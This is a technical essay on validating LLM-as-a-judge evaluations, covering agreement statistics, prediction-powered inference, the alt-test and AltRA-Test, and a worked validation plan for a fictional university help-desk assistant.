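Both judges separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma 3 (0.09 and 0.18). The 95% intervals for the raw scores and the shared correction excluded zero, so a reader would have thought the wrong ranking was well established. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals ran from about −64 points to at least +34, too wide to be useful in practice.

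Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that they are safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

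### Adding a small human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. It measures the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The estimated pass rate is the judge's pass rate on a large sample, plus the difference between the human and judge pass rates (human minus judge) on a small labelled sample.

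For example, staff label 200 randomly chosen answers from assistant B and pass 58% of them. The judge passes 68% of the same answers, so its pass rate is 10 points too high. It also passes 70% of another 2,000 answers, and subtracting the 10 points gives an estimate that staff would pass 60% of them.

The calculation can also start from the human labels. The judge passed 68% of the labelled answers and 70% of the others, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly worse, so the estimate rises from 58% to 60%. Because the judge is unreliable, a tuned version of the method, PPI++, adds only a fraction of those two points. The best fraction here is about 0.52, which gives 59%. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, the fraction is zero and the estimate is the human average.

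The next table compares the methods for assistant B, using the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| **2,000 judge verdicts alone** | ±2.0 points | 10 points too high |
| **200 human labels alone** | ±6.8 points | None |
| **Both, with the Rogan–Gladen correction** | ±11.5 points | None |
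| **Both, with prediction-powered inference** | ±6.7 points | None |
| **Both, with the tuned version** | ±5.8 points | None |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but also the most misleading. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because dividing by J doubles the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation.

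Lee and colleagues, who favour the Rogan–Gladen correction, also worked out when it beats human labels alone. For this to happen, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time when about half of the answers are good, and more often otherwise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

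They argue for the correction because labels often come from an earlier period. Suppose the team labelled its 200 answers when 60% of the assistant's answers were good, and an update then raised that share to 80%. The judge now passes 80%. Subtracting the old 10 points would give 70%, but the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 80%. This works only if the update didn't change the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly. New labels are safer when the team can collect them.

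Prediction-powered inference doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge either. On the biology questions, the tuned version correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true value.

### How many human labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that, for pass/fail labels, no unbiased method can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference when the team labels a random sample. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

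1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For pass/fail labels, ρ is the phi coefficient, which equals kappa when the judge and the people have the same pass rate. This gives kappa a practical meaning for averages.

| Correlation (or kappa, with equal pass rates) | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| **0.2** | 208 |
| **0.4** | 238 |
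| **0.6** | 313 |
| **0.8** | 556 |

A judge with a kappa of 0.4 therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 16%. That may still be worthwhile, since the judge's verdicts cost little.

The limit of one half mentioned earlier follows from this formula. If the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the share of answers that are good, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and each label is worth at most two. The judge then makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers. For example, if 90% of answers are good and the judge agrees with people on 90%, it makes ten mistakes per hundred answers, and a judge that passes everything would also make ten, one for each bad answer.

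In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, the saving was more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, it was always less than half.

The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the ceiling rises from two to four. A good reference answer can have this effect. The limit also applies only to estimates that remain unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. A team that assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every system can rank the systems without new labels, but the ranking may be wrong if the assumption is false.

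### Weak kappas and rankings in practice

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether judges with weak agreement still rank systems well. Five judges compared pairs of responses from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine systems. Each battle had one human vote. They had predicted low kappas but rankings close to the human one.

The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each judge put in the same order as people did. The last column covers only the 23 pairs where human preference was at least 10 points from an even split, and counts those where samples of up to 100 judge verdicts did not reliably favour the same system as the human votes.

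| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs in the human order (of 36) | Clear preferences not recovered (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 0.30 | 34 | 1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.27 | 34 | 1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.22 | 30 | 6 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.20 | 30 | 8 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 0.05 | 21 | 16 |

Only the first half of the prediction held. Two judges produced rankings very close to the human one, but Luna's was not much better than a random order, which would agree with the human ranking on 18 pairs on average.

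The kappas are low partly because of the human labels. Only one user voted on each battle, and that user's taste may have been unusual. The judges also declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles, and each tie counted as a disagreement because Han and Kim had excluded human ties. This kind of noise lowers kappa but mostly averages out in a ranking. With Flash-Lite and Haiku, 25 verdicts were enough to recover the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas on eight pairs it took at least 50 human votes.

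For the other three judges, more verdicts would often not have helped, because the judge preferred the other system or had almost no preference. Opus and Sonnet are larger than Haiku, so the results show which judge's preferences are closest to those of Arena users, not necessarily which judge is right most often.

Kappa predicted ranking quality here, since the judges come in nearly the same order on both measures. But judges with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.3 misplaced anywhere from two to six pairs, and a team without human votes couldn't have known how many its judge misplaced.

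#### Legal reasoning

A small study of legal reasoning also found weak agreement alongside a stable ranking. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared three prompts: a plain prompt, one with an expert's description of the Court's four-step test, and one with steps the model derived from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students and three LLM judges scored how thoroughly each response covered the steps. All six could see the Court's assessment, so this was reference-based judging.

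| Prompt | Students' average (0 to 5) | Judges' average (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert's steps** | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| **Steps from the guide** | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| **Plain** | 3.95 | 3.61 |

On single cases, the judges' scores had Spearman correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. But every student and every judge ranked the prompts in the same order, and the gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.50 points for the students and 0.52 for the judges.

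Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, since they agreed much more with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41) than with the students. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the students barely agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.09). This was partly because their scores clustered near the top of the scale. With ratings this noisy, even a judge that perfectly captured the students' shared view would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average.

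The ranking was also easy to get right. A single model wrote all the responses, so the judges had less reason to treat one set differently from another. The best prompt listed the steps the raters were looking for. With only three prompts, a random order would be right one time in six. The three judges don't count as three independent confirmations, because their errors probably overlap.

#### Interpreting interviews

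*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared five models. Each model wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the interpretations, and people rated a sample of 60, with 12 from each model and three raters per interpretation.

| Model | Human score (rank) | Judge score (rank) |
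|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 4.05 (1) | 4.82 (3) |
| **Qwen 3 32B** | 3.94 (2) | 4.94 (1) |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 3.78 (3) | 4.92 (2) |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 3.58 (4) | 4.14 (5) |
| **Command R+** | 3.48 (5) | 4.54 (4) |

The rank correlation was 0.60, but with five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The judge's scores also averaged about 0.9 points too high on the five-point scale.

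Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models and having people choose among the rest. The judge and the raters agreed on the bottom two models, but a random ranking would match the raters' bottom two one time in ten. Gemini's sentences often broke off in the middle, which made them easy to mark down. The advice is sensible, but this study alone is weak evidence for it.

The comments on single excerpts are more informative. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not stated any astonishment. If one model infers unstated meaning more often than the others, a judge like this will mark it down on average, however many excerpts are scored.

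### Four uses of judge scores

The same judge can be good enough for one purpose and not for another, because each use is sensitive to different errors.

| Use | Most damaging error | Human labels that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking systems** | Error rates that differ between systems | A sample from every system |
| **Tracking one system** | Error rates that change over time | A fixed set, plus regular new samples |
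| **Flagging answers for review** | Bad answers that the judge passes | A sample of unflagged answers |
| **Accepting or rejecting single answers** | Any single mistake, according to the harm it does | Enough bad answers to measure specificity |

Ranking systems demands the least of an LLM judge when the systems differ a lot in quality but are similar in style. The ranking can then be right even if kappa is low and the judge is much too lenient, as long as it is equally lenient with every system. When the systems are close in quality, even a small difference in the judge's error rates between them can decide the order.

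Tracking one assistant avoids comparisons between different models, but the judge's error rates can still change. An update to the assistant may replace obvious mistakes with plausible ones. The judge may change too if its provider releases a new version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a worse assistant from a changed judge. The team keeps a fixed set of human-labeled answers and regularly has the current judge rescore them. Since the answers and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on this set.

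In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for a false positive. Li's method uses a measure of evidence that keeps the overall false-alarm rate low however often the team checks it.

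A fixed set of labelled answers can't show that users have started asking different questions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this alone can make an unchanged judge stop agreeing with people. A help desk's judge, for example, would disagree with people if it kept applying an old deferral policy after a new one took effect. The team therefore needs newly labelled answers as well.

**Flagging** depends on single verdicts, but people check the answers that the judge fails, so some false alarms are acceptable. Of 1,000 answers from assistant A, 200 are bad. The judge from the first example fails 120 of these and 80 good ones. Staff who read the 200 flagged answers would find 120 bad ones, compared with about 40 in a random 200. A judge with a kappa of 0.50 therefore saves staff time, but 80 of the 800 answers it passes are bad. The flagged answers are also not representative of overall quality,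 since 60% of them are bad, compared with 20% of all answers.

**Accepting or rejecting** single answers demands the most from a judge, because no person checks each verdict and errors can't average out over many answers. With the same judge, users would receive the 800 accepted answers, one in ten of which would be wrong, and the judge would block 80 good answers. Halving the error rate may be a worthwhile improvement for film recommendations, but probably not for exam deadlines. For only 2% of accepted answers to be wrong, the judge would need a specificity of about 93% instead of 60%. To be 95% confident that it reaches that level, the team would need a validation sample with about 40 bad answers, even if the judge caught them all, which means labelling roughly 200 random answers.

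*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether the system serves, revises or drops short texts explaining recommendations. Every week, people label about 300 texts from all three outcomes. The sample must include served texts because the judge's most harmful mistakes are among them. The reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the rubric did not cover, and these did not necessarily lower measured agreement.

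## Procedures for deciding whether a judge may be used

A team can't tell from a kappa of 0.5 whether it should use its judge. Some researchers have therefore designed tests that give a yes-or-no answer, and others have listed what a team should measure and report. Most of the tests determine whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. A judge can pass such a test and still be unsuitable, because the reviewers may not be accurate enough for the job.

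### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test, the alt-test, that compares the judge with each human reviewer in turn. It needs at least three reviewers. For pass/fail or other category labels, it works as follows.

1. Leave out one reviewer. For each answer, find the share of the remaining reviewers who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out reviewer.
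2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out reviewer, and how often the reviewer does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the reviewer's figure to allow for the judge's lower cost. The judge wins if a paired t-test shows that its own figure is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the judge wins against, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

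The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts are the most expensive. With this margin, a judge can win a comparison even if it does worse than the expert. For example, if the judge matches the other reviewers better than the left-out expert on 5 of 100 answers, the expert does better on 15, and they tie on 80, then the judge does at least as well on 85% of answers and the expert on 95%. Subtracting the margin lowers the expert's figure to 75%, so the judge wins (p ≈ 0.01). If the comparisons with the other two experts look the same, the judge passes with a winning rate of 1, although it did worse than every expert. The margin also ignores how much harm a mistake does. A wrong exam deadline does the same harm whether the reviewers are experts or crowdworkers, but the judge is given a larger margin when they are experts.

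Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models couldn't process images, so the image tasks used only the other four.

| Dataset | What the raters did | Human raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CEBaB-S** | Gave the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| **CEBaB-A** | Labelled the sentiment about parts of a restaurant visit | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
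| **Framing** | Answered yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| **Lesion** | Scored features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| **LGBTeen** | Assessed emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| **10K Prompts** | Rated the quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| **WAX** | Named the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
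| **KiloGram** | Described abstract shapes in images | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| **MT-Bench** | Compared two conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| **SummEval** | Rated summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

These results come from prompts without examples. With four examples in the prompt, two judges also reached average winning rates above 0.5 on SummEval, so MT-Bench was the only dataset that no judge passed. The models are old now, but the variation across tasks is still informative. Within one dataset, all the models passed on the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on their shapes, so a team should run the test separately for each criterion.

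Failing the test doesn't show that a judge is worse than people, because a judge passes only if there is enough evidence that it is good enough. On MT-Bench, each expert had labelled about 82 comparisons, and each comparison had only about two human labels. The judge and the left-out expert were therefore usually compared with only one other person, so chance could have a large effect on the result.

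#### A judge that passes everything

The basic test has a more serious weakness on samples where nearly all answers are good. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 answers and pass 90 of them. A judge that passes everything ties with each expert on 90 answers and loses on 10, so it scores 90%. Each expert scores 100%, which the margin lowers to 80%. The judge therefore beats all three experts and passes the test, although it detected none of the 10 bad answers.

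Calderon and colleagues also recommend comparing judges by the average of each judge's figures from step 2. GPT-4o's score of 0.77 on MT-Bench, for example, means that it did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of comparisons. The score can mislead when most answers are correct, because the judge that passes everything would score 0.90. The paper includes a modified test for unbalanced labels, which a team should use if its assistant is usually right.

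### Too few shared labels

Calderon and colleagues suggest having the reviewers label 50 to 100 answers. The best judge for a dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 answers at the largest margin, but typically needed 100 to 150 at the smallest. A small sample can easily produce a false "no". In their results on 10K Prompts, GPT-4o had a winning rate of 0.69 with all the data, but averaged only 0.27 across repeated samples of three annotators and 100 items. A judge must win against at least two of the three annotators to pass, so GPT-4o can't have passed in more than about 40% of those samples.

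A judge can also look better than it is when few responses have been labelled by more than one person. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models abandon a position under attack, checked its judge against human labels on 152 responses, but only 30 of them had labels from two people. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The study attributes the errors mainly to ambiguous cases rather than a faulty judge. That may be right, but if the labels are balanced, the 95% interval around 0.395 runs from about 0.07 to 0.72. The sample is therefore too small to rule out that the two people agree with each other much better than they agree with the judge.

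Suppose two reviewers have a true kappa of 0.6 with each other but only 0.4 with the judge, and the team accepts any judge whose measured kappa is at least as high as the reviewers'. If the judge's kappa comes from 150 answers and the reviewers' from 30, a rough calculation puts the chance of wrongly accepting the judge at about 11%. If the reviewers' kappa comes from 100 answers instead, the chance falls to about 3%. This calculation treats the two estimates as independent and the labels as balanced. About half the time, the same rule would reject a judge whose true kappa equals the reviewers', however many answers they label.

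#### AltRA-Test

Often the same people can't label every answer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the alt-test's three authors, adapts the alt-test for this situation. It requires at least three human labels per answer, but they can come from different people each time.

The test draws a random sample of the answers, with replacement, and picks three human labels for each one. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per answer with the judge's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this procedure, 300 times in the paper. The judge passes if alpha drops by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha) in at least 95% of the runs. For example, if the human alpha is 0.6, the drop must be less than 0.04.

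This version is much better at rejecting a judge that passes every answer. If three reviewers pass 90% of answers and have an alpha of 0.6, replacing one of them with that judge lowers alpha to about 0.27, far below the permitted 0.56.

Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the right labels. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were less accurate. These simulations used four possible labels, and the test requires more items when the labels are pass/fail.

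They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each judge used whichever prompt worked best. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because trying several prompts gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

Only one dataset had independently known answers, a set of small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, although policy answers are rarely as clear-cut as the category of a photograph.

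The permitted drop grows as people disagree more, so in the simulations even random labels could pass the test when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Judge's Verdict

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges of answers from retrieval-based assistants. Three experts and the models scored each of 1,994 responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

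The procedure has two stages. The first removes every judge whose scores have a correlation below 0.80 with the experts' average, which left 36 judges. The second averages the judge's kappas with the three experts and converts the result to a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of experts. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones, so 27 passed.

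The second stage is needed because correlation does not measure how lenient or harsh a judge is. In an example from the paper, a judge that scores everything about 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with the experts but a kappa of 0.45.

The weak part is σ, the spread of just three numbers. It measures how evenly the experts agree with one another, not how precisely the study measured any kappa. If one expert had agreed less with the other two, σ would have been larger and a wider range of kappas would have counted as human-like. If all three pairs had agreed equally well, σ would have been zero and practically no judge could have qualified. The cut-off of 1 is also a convention. Lowering it to 0.5 lets 18 judges pass, and raising it to 1.96 lets 33 pass.

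The published figures are also not fully consistent. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between experts as 0.801, but their z-scores imply an average of about 0.78. For example, one Qwen model has a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04. If the average were 0.801 and the spread stayed the same, only about 12 to 16 of the 27 judges would pass, and none would be super-consistent.

A team with a reference-free judge can't rely on this ranking because every judge in the study had the correct answer. The team could use the study's approach of comparing the judge with each reviewer, but should replace σ with a confidence interval for the difference between the kappas.

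### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistency may mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult cases. Their data provide little basis for choosing between these explanations, because the four judges' kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 are barely above those of the experts, and the 95% interval for a single kappa is roughly ±0.025 even with 1,994 responses.

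In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed AltRA-Test with step-by-step reasoning, adding the judge raised agreement above the human level. If the judge's and reviewers' mistakes are all independent, the judge is more accurate than a typical reviewer in those combinations. The results on photographs support this interpretation for tasks with clear answers.

A judge can do well on the alt-test by copying the habits of the majority of reviewers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, the ideal judge under this test always gives the reviewers' majority label, even when the majority is wrong.

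A judge may also agree with people often just because it rarely objects. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this with BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. Validators looked for faulty pairs, which made up about 5.5% of the total, and the study scored each validator against the majority verdict of other people.

| Validator | Agreement with the majority | Share of faulty pairs found |
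|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 86.9% | 47% |
| **Panel of LLM judges** | 94.9% | 11% |

Agreement alone is a poor basis for comparing the panel with a person, because a validator that flagged nothing would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs. The panel scored far better on agreement, but the person found four times as many faults as the panel did, while also raising many false alarms.

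### Choosing which answers to label

A team can label only a small share of its answers, and a random sample may be unusually easy or hard for the judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose a more typical sample.

Suppose a team has 1,000 answers but can have people label only 100. The judge and several other models score all 1,000, and the team computes how well the judge agrees with the other models. It then draws 20 random sets of 100 answers and has people label only the set on which this agreement is closest to the figure for all 1,000.

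Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the method had an average error 18.7% lower than random sampling and needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same precision. In a medical example with expensive experts, this saved up to $1,041.67.

The method's advantage over random selection was smaller for the decision a team faces, which is whether the judge's agreement is above a chosen threshold. The method beat random selection in about 65% of comparisons for that decision, compared with about 84% for estimating the agreement itself. Unell and colleagues tested Krippendorff's alpha, two rank correlations and the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores), but not Cohen's kappa.

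The method assumes that when the models agree unusually well on a sample, the judge and people will too. This may fail when the models share a blind spot. For example, they might all accept a plausible but outdated deadline that people would object to. The chosen set is also not a simple random sample, so the usual confidence intervals don't strictly apply. The method makes most sense for comparing early judge prompts, where a quick estimate is enough. A random sample is easier to defend for the final decision.

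### A protocol and a reporting checklist

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes), the audit of 21 judges, also proposes a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol for teams about to deploy a judge.

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha with any raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of responses in both orders, and measure how far the judge's preference for the first position is from 50%.
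3. Run the judge at least three times with its randomness setting at zero and without reusing stored outputs.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The steps follow from problems that the audit found, but the numbers are conventions. A judge just under the limit in step 5 could still choose the answer shown first in nearly 60% of cases. Steps 2 and 5 apply only to pairwise judging. A team whose judge scores single answers could instead change something irrelevant, such as the formatting, and see how many scores change.

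The largest gap is that a team can complete all five steps using only public benchmarks. The judges' ranks changed so much between benchmarks in the same audit that a team also needs labels for its own assistant's answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch's reporting checklist has eleven items, which apply to any data a team uses. Its items include naming the type of score before the statistic, reporting raw agreement together with kappa, and giving the confusion matrix. For pass/fail labels, authors should report at most one of the five correlations that are identical on such labels. If every answer got the same label on a criterion, they should give the counts and mark kappa for that criterion as not available.

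Authors should report how they handled ties, abstentions and unusable outputs, and how common each was. If they left any out, they should report what share of the answers remained. If they kept abstentions as a third label, they should say how much weight they gave each kind of disagreement. Authors who use several judges should report one measure of agreement between the judges and a confusion matrix for each judge.

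The last item to report is how results were combined across criteria, because a pooled kappa can hide poor agreement on one criterion, as it did with the chemistry answers.

| | Protocol | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Kappa beside raw agreement** | Yes | Yes |
| **Confusion matrix** | No | Yes |
| **Ties and abstentions** | No | Yes |
| **Repeated runs** | Yes | No |
| **Position bias** | Yes | No |
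| **More than one dataset** | Yes | No |
| **Required sample size** | No | No |
| **Level of agreement needed** | No | No |

The two lists complement each other well, and a team can follow both with little extra work. Neither includes a standard for when a judge is good enough, so the team has to decide that for its own use.

### A validation plan for a policy assistant

The following plan is for an imaginary university help desk. Its assistant answered 2,400 questions last term. The judge is given the question, the assistant's answer, the passages the assistant retrieved and a rubric, but no reference answer. The judge is to screen new answers from February 2027, and staff will read the ones it fails.

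#### Sample and label balance

In January, the team finishes the judge's prompt and runs it on all 2,400 answers. The judge passes 2,000 and fails 400. Staff then label a random 200 of the passed answers and a random 100 of the failed ones, leaving out any used to write the prompt. They label a larger share of the failed answers because a simple random sample would contain few bad answers. The team corrects for this when it calculates the results.

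#### Raters

Three staff members who apply the policies label each answer as good or bad. They can look up any policy, including those the search missed, and they don't see the judge's verdicts. They start with 30 practice answers and add a rule to the rubric for each unclear case. This practice is worthwhile because raters can score differently. In the JAMN Bot study, Farinas and colleagues report average correctness scores of 1.14 for one rater and 1.28 and 1.30 for the other two.

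All three staff members then label the same 100 answers and divide the other 200 among themselves. Whenever a staff label differs from the judge's verdict, a colleague checks the policy without knowing which label is the judge's. The colleague also checks 30 answers on which the staff and the judge agreed, in case both were wrong.

#### Statistics

Suppose the labels come out like this.

| | Answers labelled | Good | Bad | Estimated bad answers in the whole group |
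|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 200 of 2,000 | 190 | 10 | 100 |
| **Judge: fail** | 100 of 400 | 40 | 60 | 240 |

In the labelled sample, the judge caught 60 of 70 bad answers (86%). But each labelled answer that the judge passed represents ten answers, and each one it failed represents four. After weighting, the judge caught about 240 of 340 bad answers (71%). Kappa is about 0.59 with or without the weights, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

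The team reports this table, the weighted sensitivity and specificity, and kappa, with 95% intervals. It also runs the judge three times to check whether its verdicts are stable. On the 100 shared answers, it computes the kappa between staff members and runs AltRA-Test. These two results are useful background but don't affect the decision, because they concern whether a judge can replace a reviewer, and at this help desk nobody has been reading most of the answers.

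#### Decision rule

Before anyone labels an answer, the team writes down three conditions. The share of bad answers among those the judge passes must be below 10%, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. At least half of the answers the judge fails must be bad, so that staff don't waste time. No passed answer in the sample may give a wrong deadline or eligibility rule.

The example meets the first two conditions. Of the answers the judge passed, 5% are bad, with an interval of about 2.4% to 9.0%, and 60% of the answers it failed are really bad. But suppose one of the ten bad answers it passed gives a student the wrong deferral deadline. The judge may then screen answers on other topics, while staff keep reading every answer about deadlines and eligibility.

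Finding no such mistake in 200 answers would only show that the rate is probably below 1.5%, so the team also takes 60 correct answers and changes one date or condition in each. If it catches all 60 errors, the team can be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 95% of mistakes like these. The assistant's own mistakes may be harder to spot, because they often come with a passage that seems to support them.

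#### Date of recheck

The team repeats the validation on 1 September 2027, before the next academic year, or earlier if anyone changes the judge's model or prompt, the assistant, or an important policy. Until then, staff label 50 new answers a month, including some that the judge passed.

#### Evidence and convention

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| **Several raters who don't see the verdicts** | Evidence: studies with separate ratings found reviewers with clearly different standards |
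| **Exactly three raters** | Convention, though both replacement tests need at least three |
| **Good/bad labels** | Weak evidence: JAMN Bot's raters often disagreed about the middle score |
| **More failed answers, with weights** | Calculation |
| **200 passed and 100 failed answers** | Calculation, once the team has chosen its limits |
| **95% intervals** | Convention |
| **Limits of 10% and one half** | The university's own judgement |
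| **Stricter rule for deadlines and eligibility** | The university's own judgement about harm |
| **Recheck after a change of model or prompt** | Evidence: such changes have shifted judges' scores on identical answers |
| **Recheck on 1 September, with 50 new labels a month** | Convention, fitted to the academic year |

The 10% limit matters more than any other number in the plan, and the university has to choose it because no study can determine it. With a 5% limit, the same judge would fail on the same results. The judge would have to miss fewer bad answers to pass, because collecting more labels would only narrow the interval around 5%.
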